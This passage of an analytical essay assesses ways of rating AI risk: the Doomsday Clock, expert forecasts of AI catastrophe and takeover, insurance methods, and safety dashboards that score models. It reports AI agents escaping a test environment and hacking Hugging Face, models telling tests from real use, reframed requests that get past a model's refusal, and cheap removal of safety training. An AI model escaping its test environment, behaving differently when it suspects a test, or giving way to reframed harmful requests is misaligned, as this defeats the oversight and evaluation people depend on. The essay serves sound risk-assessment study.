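Krauss said the number comes from long discussion among people who have studied each threat but is "frankly arbitrary", and that readers should look at whether the hand has moved forward or back. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a minute on the clock has no defined meaning. An ordinal scale can be useful without equal steps, as the avalanche levels are.

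But the direction of the clock's movement can't by itself support the Bulletin's most quoted claim, that the world is closer to catastrophe than ever before. That claim requires the 2026 setting to be comparable with the one from 1953, when a single editor judged only the danger of nuclear war. The Doomsday Clock has no definition of two minutes, whereas avalanche forecasters in different decades can at least refer to the same written definition of level 3. If each board mainly judges the change since last year, small errors can also add up over decades.

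The lack of a published method makes this harder to check. A student ethics team at Stanford that examined the clock couldn't tell how many seconds the Trump administration had added or the Biden administration had removed. The students wanted a rubric showing how events translate into seconds. Bronson had told Pinker to acquaint himself with the board's "painstaking and serious process", but the students had spent hours in the Bulletin's archives and still couldn't reconstruct it. In Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, declined to give the exact details "because that's the policy".

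Secrecy is hard to defend in a public warning. The people who draw the US Drought Monitor also use judgment, but anyone can compare their map with the measurements. The Bulletin could keep its clock and still publish each group's view of whether its own field had become more dangerous. Readers would then know whether AI was a reason the hand moved.

In *The Trouble with Doomsday*, Rühle (2017), a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, questioned whether the board has the right expertise. He argued that a physicist who can design a weapon isn't necessarily an authority on deterrence, and that a Nobel Prize in biology does little to qualify someone to judge the chance of war. He also doubted that cyberattacks and climate change belong on the same dial as nuclear war.

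The board's membership partly addresses this. It has included social scientists such as Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear weapons policy, and members with different specialities prepare their own assessments. In its Q&A, reposted by Middle East Transparent, the Bulletin compares itself to a doctor who considers lab tests and conversations with the patient before making a diagnosis. But doctors have seen other patients with the same illness, while Holz pointed out that there are no statistics on the end of civilisation because it hasn't happened. Even if every specialist is right about their own field, someone still has to decide how a new pathogen compares with a lapsed arms treaty. Anyone combining several AI hazards into one rating would face the same difficulty.

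Rühle also complained that the keepers moved the hand back early in Barack Obama's presidency because they expected him to make progress on disarmament, so they were encouraging a policy instead of assessing its results. This is easier to fix than his other complaint, because an AI rating could count only the safeguards already in place, not those a company or government has promised.

### Alarm without an action

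An avalanche danger level comes with advice that changes as the level rises, but the Doomsday Clock gives people no reason to act differently at 85 seconds to midnight than at 89. The New Statesman called the clock disempowering because 90 seconds suggests that it is too late to act. Rühle thought it would push some people into activism and others into fatalism.

The Bulletin responds that every statement includes a list of remedies. The 2026 list included talks between the United States and Russia on their nuclear arsenals, and international agreements to reduce the chance that people use AI to create biological threats. Krauss argued that the clock can offer hope because the problems are political and therefore solvable, and that readers can vote, march or write letters. IMD similarly says its clock should raise awareness, not alarm.

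These are mostly tasks for governments, and the public can help only indirectly, partly because nobody can personally avoid a nuclear war or many of the harms that an AI rating would cover. The clocks' keepers could still state what would change at a particular setting. IMD came close in March 2026 when it named developments that might move its clock next, such as agents that run continuously across organisations with little human oversight. It did not say how far the hand would move or what anyone should then do.

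### The case for the clocks

Defenders of the Doomsday Clock can accept most of these criticisms. The Conversation's 2024 article accepts that the clock is subjective and imprecise, but argues that critics are judging a symbol as if it were a risk assessment. It recommends assessing risk with other tools, such as national risk registers and the World Economic Forum's yearly survey of about 1,500 experts. But few people could name the top risk in last year's survey, while the clock makes headlines every January.

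People also remember the Doomsday Clock. The Clash and The Who mentioned it in songs, it appears throughout the graphic novel *Watchmen*, and Trivial Pursuit has asked players about it. A teacher can sketch the history of the nuclear age with a few of its settings, such as two minutes to midnight in 1953 and 17 in 1991. In a reply to Pinker, the psychiatrist and anti-nuclear campaigner Eric Chivian (2018) made the more basic argument that people who don't recognise a danger will never find the will to prevent it.

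The yearly announcement also gives journalists and critics a date on which to question the experts. Shapira's interview, for example, took place because the clock had just moved, and it produced an estimate for losing control of AI that the clock couldn't show. An AI rating could use a fixed publication date the same way, provided that its issuer had to explain each change.

### What the dispute rests on

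Neither side in these exchanges cites a study that measured how the clocks affect their audiences or compared their settings with another measure of risk. The dispute rests on argument and a few anecdotes. Rühle cites a professor who asked students to design their own Doomsday Clocks. Many resented that the original starts in the last 15 minutes, and they set their own clocks to nine, ten or eleven o'clock because they had more faith in people's ability to cope. These students were all in one class, so their responses can't show how the wider public reacts.

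Pinker's broader case against talk of doom does use a survey, which *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes and disputes. In 2013, researchers surveyed people in four English-speaking countries. Among those who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. But the survey wasn't about the clock, and it can't show whether warnings made people withdraw or whether people who had already withdrawn were more pessimistic. (A later section covers research on fear and action.)

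Vaidyanathan, who coached the Stanford students and defended the clock against some of their criticisms, asked the Bulletin to study the clock's effects more systematically. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by showing one group of people the clock, another a danger level with a description, and a third neither, then asking people in each group what they thought the danger was, when they expected a disaster and what they planned to do. A second survey some months later would show whether they had acted on their plans.

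## How useful are predictions of specific AI incidents?

A prediction of a specific AI incident can be publicly proved wrong, unlike a symbolic clock. It also gives governments and insurers a number they can use in calculations, which clocks and danger levels don't. But experts' probabilities for the worst AI harms differ by a factor of more than 100, and too few severe incidents have happened to show who is right. A hazard rating only partly avoids this problem because it also contains a prediction.

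### What a probability is good for

Suppose that spending $200 million a year on protecting power grids would halve the chance of an AI-enabled attack costing $50 billion. If the chance is now 2 per cent a year, the protection prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million a year, so it is worth the money. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, the protection prevents an expected loss of only $50 million a year, so it is not worth the money. An official who knows only that the danger is "considerable" can't tell whether to fund it.

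Other industries set safety limits as probabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. They think similar limits would make decisions about AI more principled. But because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend that companies mainly use such limits to help decide which capabilities need extra safeguards. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

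A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten possible incidents a 10 per cent chance this year, and one of them happens:

Brier score = (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = (0.09 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09

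A colleague who gave each incident 1 per cent would score about 0.098, which is slightly worse. Exaggerating doesn't help, since a forecaster who believes the chance is 10 per cent gets the best expected score by saying so. But if none of the ten incidents had happened, the first forecaster would have scored 0.01 and the colleague a better 0.0001. Because a single incident can reverse the ranking, it takes many forecasts of rare events to find out who is good at them.

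### What forecasters expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 AI risks, experts in the relevant field spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, defines the top level, "catastrophic", to include more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, and intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy.

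The experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments take no new precautions specific to AI. They also gave estimates that assume practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
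| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. Readers also can't add them up, because one disaster could count under several categories.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the wave held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. Experts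 and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031.

The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if rapidly.

Some researchers give much higher figures. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, began a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth and that even an American president could not stop them. A week later, in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he called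 the danger over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He was speaking as a private citizen, as *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes.

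These forecasts are hard to reconcile. The LEAP experts' answers imply a roughly 16 per cent chance (0.62 × 0.25) by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 21.5 per cent by 2030 for a million deaths or the same financial loss, from dangerous capabilities alone, although the deadlier outcome should be less likely. The difference may be partly because the second survey's "catastrophic" level also covers harms such as the loss of democracy, and because its experts could count damage that builds up over many events. An official who wanted one number for a budget would still have to choose between the two forecasts.

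### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

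| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Scored as a single yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 per cent gets 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have got a better score, 0.25. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

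A more recent forecast also looks too low. In April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

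These forecasts are all about what AI can do, not about harm. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so we can't tell from the record whether Christiano or a sceptic is closer to the truth. But the record is a reason to suspect that some estimates of harm are too low. LEAP's experts expect more harm if progress is rapid, so a group that underestimates progress will probably underestimate harm too.

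### Why forecasts of incidents are hard to check

Severe incidents are rare. If the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent a year, the probability of a decade without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, that probability is about 90 per cent. A decade without a disaster would favour the lower figure, but only by a factor of about 2.6.

Even when a relevant event occurs, a prediction's definitions can exclude it. LEAP's panelists gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion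 and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a cyberattack that caused $50 billion in losses would fit neither category.

Readers can also misunderstand the question forecasters answered. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that one question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording but said its main findings were unaffected.

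Experts disagree too much about AI risk for an average of their forecasts to settle the question. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This is a sensible use of event predictions, because people can check for early signs even if they can't check the forecast of a catastrophe.

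A warning can also be impossible to score if people act on it. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If the companies agree and no takeover follows, nobody will be able to tell whether his 50 per cent forecast of a takeover if they did nothing was wrong, or whether stopping prevented one.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

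To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often losses occur and how large they are. Allen (2026) says these data are missing for AI and proposes a database of incidents (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Anthropic has told investors that its own insurance may not cover a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

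The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks insurers can start insuring AI without a long record, because they did so for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes an exercise that the US Treasury runs every year. Officials write a detailed scenario of an attack that has never happened, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The scenario specifies the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Estimated losses in one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to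 run.

Carpenter and his co-authors want similar scenarios for AI. A scenario might involve an AI-triggered financial collapse or a new pathogen. Insurers already know how to estimate the cost of lost business or medical care, whatever caused it. Writing the scenarios would also draw attention to precautions people could take now.

But the insurers in the terrorism exercise estimate only the loss from an attack, not how likely it is. The exercise shows that experts can estimate the size of an unprecedented disaster, while pricing insurance requires estimating its likelihood too. The price of terrorism insurance also partly reflects a public guarantee, because the government covers most of the losses above a certain level.

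*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. An insurer who relies on past losses treats the last two groups as if they cost nothing. The paper proposes that one team write scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. In the simplest version of the model, the expected annual loss is the average number of disasters a year multiplied by the average cost. A disaster that happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion would add $2 billion a year. The result is only as reliable as the underwriters' estimate of how often disasters happen, and they have no more past disasters to learn from than anyone else.

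Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI. Suppose an assessor divides an attack on a hospital network into four steps. A group attempts the attack (0.3 in a given year), an AI model gives the group help it couldn't get elsewhere (0.2), the defences fail (0.1) and the hospitals can't recover for weeks (0.1). Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all four happening in a given year is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000.

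Splitting the estimate into steps lets a critic say which one looks wrong, but the errors in the steps multiply. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could be up to 81 times too high or too low, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 135,000 to 1 in 20. For this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. They also acknowledge that a neural network, unlike a power station, doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system can fail in ways no assessor listed.

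Smaller incidents can improve some of the estimates. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, expect minor harms from AI hacking to appear before major ones, because attackers will break into weak systems before well-defended ones. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that AI agents can carry out such an attack, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately removed safeguards.

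### Is a rating a prediction in disguise?

A hazard rating also implies a prediction, although people who distrust all these numbers might prefer a rating because it seems to avoid one. Suppose an AI rating service raises its cyberattack rating from "moderate" to "high". The change gives readers a reason to act differently only if severe harm is more likely or larger at "high", and that is a prediction others can test. Caputo and colleagues make this explicit by defining their risk tiers by expected harm. Avalanche levels pass such a test, since the risk of a ski tour roughly triples from level 2 to level 3.

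A hazard rating describes present conditions, but it also implies a conditional prediction. Calling a frayed rope dangerous means that it is more likely to break if somebody climbs on it, even if nobody does today. Similarly, the Australian fire rating describes how a fire would behave if one started. An advantage of conditional predictions is that testers can attack an AI system's safeguards themselves instead of waiting for criminals to do it. However, these tests don't measure how many criminals are trying, which a public rating of danger has to take into account.

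Counting incidents at each level would test whether a higher rating means more danger. Suppose the rating is "moderate" for 12 months and "high" for another 12, and investigators count 12 serious cyber incidents in the "moderate" months and 24 in the "high" months. If the level made no difference and the incidents were independent, the "high" months would have at least 24 of the 36 only about 3 per cent of the time. If there were instead one catastrophe in the "moderate" months and two in the "high" months, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would put at least two of the three in the "high" months half the time. Investigators could therefore test an AI rating on smaller incidents long before they could test it on catastrophes. The results would be only indirect evidence about catastrophes, which may have different causes. Incidents could also rise along with the rating only because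 more people use AI each month.

A rating is a weaker claim than a probability. People who disagree about whether the yearly chance of a disaster has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent or from 10 to 20 per cent can still agree that the level should rise from "moderate" to "high". But the level alone can't justify spending the $200 million to protect the power grid, so someone has to supply a probability. The issuer could attach a rough probability range to each level, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with their bands, or investors could convert the levels into probabilities themselves. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens, and would base part of what each AI developer pays on a safety index that works like a credit rating.

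The issuer of a rating has to state which harms it covers, how long each level applies and whether a higher level means those harms are more likely, larger or both, but can leave out the day of an attack, the hospital it will hit and the person behind it. If a service that rates AI hazards left the period undefined, as MI5 does with its terrorism levels, it could defend a "high" rating after every month without an incident by saying that the harm was still to come.

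## What do dashboards that score AI models measure?

Several organisations publish scores for how dangerous AI models are. They test each model on benchmarks, which are sets of questions and tasks, and turn the results into a number, a grade or a colour. Anyone issuing an AI hazard rating would probably start from these scores, which cover capability and part of the safeguards, but not deployment.

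### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control for models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

Concordia uses benchmarks that measure either capability or safety. In BioLP-Bench, a capability benchmark, models look for mistakes in laboratory protocols. SOSBench-Bio, a safety benchmark, measures how often a model refuses harmful questions about biology. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each field and combines the two into a risk index, which is high when a model is very capable and has poor safeguards.

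Some comparisons don't depend on how Concordia combines the scores. Suppose model A scores 70 for capability and 40 for safety, model B scores 50 and 30, and model C scores 60 and 60. A is more capable and less safe than C, so it is more dangerous by any sensible formula. A and B are harder to rank, because A is more capable but B is less safe. A model is on what Concordia calls the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. In 2025 most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They scored far higher for capability than other models, but about the same for safety.

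The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, showed that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control.

A record like this can only rise or stay the same, so a public rating based on it could never come down, even if every developer improved its safeguards. Scores for individual developers' models can fall, as they did for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, which peaked early in three of the four fields and then became less risky. The risk scores of the GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout.

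The fields have since diverged. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the first-quarter report with the headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A single rating for all four fields could have hidden this difference. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold.

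The largest rise in the 2025 report was 50 per cent, so a severalfold rise may be a sharp acceleration. It may also come from a new version of the index that changed the tests or the scale. If the index jumps at a threshold, a small improvement in a model can also cause a large rise in its score. Whatever the cause, a risk index three times as high doesn't mean that severe harm is three times as likely.

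### EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index

Researchers at EuroSafeAI and several universities built the Systemic Risk Index for people who don't work in AI. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The researchers matched the four kinds of severe harm in the European Commission's code to 19 public benchmarks and drew 1,188 test items from them. They then tested 18 models in three stages.

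In the first stage, the model gets each item in its published form. These results don't count towards the final score, because public test items may have been in the model's training data. In the second stage, the researchers change the item without changing the harm. They reword it, make it more or less formal, turn a request into a question about how one would do it, or ask the model to reconsider its first answer. In the third stage, another AI model writes a realistic setting for the request, with a job for the tested model, background documents and a user under pressure.

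One item is a request for an AI system that spreads propaganda to divide people by gender and undermine feminist movements. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused it in its original form. In the third stage, the same request came from a strategist at a consulting firm, with a meeting transcript and an analyst's report attached, and the model began to outline an approach.

Where an item has a fixed answer, a program grades the response. Otherwise two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, grade it separately. The dashboard then shows a safety score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and a letter grade from F− to A+. Users can choose between the average over all versions of each item and a worst-case score, which counts only the model's least safe response to each item. These are the results for five of the models, to the nearest point:

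| Model | Original items | Reworded | Realistic settings | Average of the last two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 87 | 93 | 90 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 79 | 88 | 84 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81 | 80 | 64 | 72 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 48 | 51 | 38 | 45 | 16 |

Qwen 3.7 Flash did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the original items but scored 24 points lower in realistic settings. Qwen and Llama have the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is 13 points lower. Across all 18 models, worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points below the averages.

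Some of that fall is automatic, because the lowest of several results can't be above their average, and adding more versions of each item can lower the worst case but never raise it. The worst-case score is useful for comparing models that took the same tests, but a score of 36 has no meaning outside those tests. Still, someone looking for dangerous help needs only one useful answer, so the average overstates the safety of a model that usually refuses.

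In Gray Swan's tracker, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, however, and a company may block an account long before the fiftieth.

### A slider that reverses the order

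The Systemic Risk Index also lets users decide how much a model's capability should count against it. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability from 0 to 100, and w is the weight the user sets with a slider. Only safety counts at w = 0, and only capability counts at w = 1. In an invented example, one model has s = 80 and c = 60, and a second is weaker on both measures, with s = 50 and c = 30.

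| Weight | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 80 | 50 |
| w = 0.5 | √(80 × 40) ≈ 56.6 | √(50 × 70) ≈ 59.2 |
| w = 1 | 40 | 70 |

The first model looks much safer than the second at w = 0 but slightly more dangerous at w = 0.5, and their ranking reverses at about w = 0.46. Test results can't show which weight is right, because that depends on how far good behaviour makes up for the ability to do harm. Letting users move the slider is an honest way to handle this, and it shows them how easily a ranking can change. A public rating can't have a slider, so its issuer would have to pick a rule and defend it.

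The capability figure is also poorly suited to rating risk because it comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures general ability. A model that improves at ordinary office work could get a worse risk score without becoming better at making weapons. Concordia's index avoids this problem by measuring capability separately in each dangerous field.

### What readers think a score means

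Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what the score meant, but only ten gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what it does not represent. Answers were also mixed on whether people noticed missing evidence and whether a total score is enough to call a company safe.

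This was a small convenience sample, and the answers measured only what people believed they had understood. Someone who had misread the score could still have given a 5, so real understanding may have been worse. But the same 21 people gave both answers, and the difference between the answers suggests a danger for any AI rating, that readers can quickly learn that 73 is better than 36 and still not know which harms, models or uses the numbers leave out.

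Specialists can also read too much into these scores. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has a dashboard with a risk index. In AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, the centre wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on that index and was therefore the safest frontier model at the time. The score shows only that the model did best on the tests in the index.

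### Shanghai's green, yellow and red zones

In its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts models into zones instead of giving them a total score. The boundaries are red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning by marking concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. To draw the lines, researchers consider where people use the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible.

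They then run tests in each risk area and compare the results with the lines. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. In the yellow zone, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is lower. Like Australia's fire levels, each zone comes with recommended actions, but these are for developers, not the public.

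In July 2025 the laboratory rated 18 models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. None crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
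| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone |

The researchers couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and they wanted more detailed study before saying more. A map with three colours can't show this uncertainty. Yellow would overstate the evidence and green would hide a real concern, so an AI rating needs some way to mark a level as uncertain.

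These placements are now old. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in a new version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in five of the areas. They made the cyber tests harder by adding 17 scenarios, for a total of 32, and found that newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. The new overview table omits the column for the zones that was in the first version. The evaluation ended on 31 January 2026, before the release of any of the current leading models. A reader who finds the 2025 table online and concludes that AI is "green" for cyberattacks would be relying on results from models that are several generations old.

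The zones are still in use. The laboratory and Concordia AI published a second version of their framework in July 2026. In November, Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI adapted it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) attaches a release decision to each zone. A developer can publish a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one.

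Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a developer can follow such a procedure, but Z.AI helped write the rules and also judged whether its own model had met them.

### How good are the tests?

A score can only be as good as its benchmarks, and benchmarks for the same danger can give different results. Concordia's first report used two tests of whether models refuse harmful biology questions. On one, 40 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths of the questions. On the other, only 15 per cent did. A correctly calculated score based only on the first test would have been much more reassuring.

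Coverage is also uneven. Emmerson and colleagues cite earlier research that compared existing benchmarks with the European code and found substantial gaps. Some harms have many tests because they are easy to write as questions, while others have hardly any. Concordia partly relies on a test of honesty to assess loss of control, because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. Dishonesty is a reasonable warning sign, but a model can answer test questions honestly and still resist being shut down. According to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the Shanghai framework also recognises accidents, such as an operator's error with an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, but none of its seven test areas covers them.

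Other tests become too easy. In the year before Concordia's first report, the top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 out of 100. Once models are close to the maximum, the capability score can hardly rise, even if they keep getting better at breaking into computers. Australia's old fire index had no maximum, so it didn't have this problem. The issuer can replace these tests with harder ones, but it must then run both sets for a while to keep this year's score comparable with last year's.

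Members of the public can understand a comparison with human experience more easily than a rise from 68.9 to 88.0. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. In 2023 models could do apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. In 2025 they started to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years. This scale also has a ceiling, and a model that completes one expert-level task isn't yet the equal of an expert.

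Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this means outsiders can't check their quality. EuroSafeAI uses public items, which anyone can inspect, and rewrites them to try to offset the risk that models have trained on the originals. The rewriting can change what an item tests. When a human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals, 83 per cent still tested the same harm. Only two-thirds of the manipulation items did, so part of the manipulation score comes from questions about something else.

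The AI graders agreed with human raters almost as closely as the humans agreed with each other. Emmerson and colleagues tested this on a sample of 95 responses, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed with each other at 0.82 and with the AI graders at 0.78 and 0.79. The graders come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the top two places on the dashboard. The comparison makes a strong bias unlikely, but the sample is too small to rule out a slight one, and it included only five responses on loss of control.

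Even a perfect test measures only the version of the model that was tested. Tse and colleagues report that people can undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and that ten unrelated examples have been enough to defeat some methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge. One skilled team can do this to an open-weight model and share the result publicly. Concordia's first report found that open and closed models had broadly similar safety scores, but the same score means less protection for an open model because anyone can download and retrain it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-funded attacker could make.

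They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour on a benchmark is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### The condition that the dashboards miss

These dashboards measure capability better than any other condition. The only safeguards they measure are those inside the model, mostly by testing whether it refuses harmful requests. A refusal rate doesn't show whether the company also watches for suspicious accounts, checks who its customers are or protects its model weights from theft. A safety score of 73 also doesn't show how much protection the model's capabilities require, which the Shanghai zones do address.

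These dashboards do not measure how widely each model is used. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and 10 million users, and another has a score of 40 and 190 million users. The simple average of the two scores is 60, but the average weighted by users is 42. If 180 million people then switched from the second model to the first, the weighted average would rise to 78, although neither model's score had changed.

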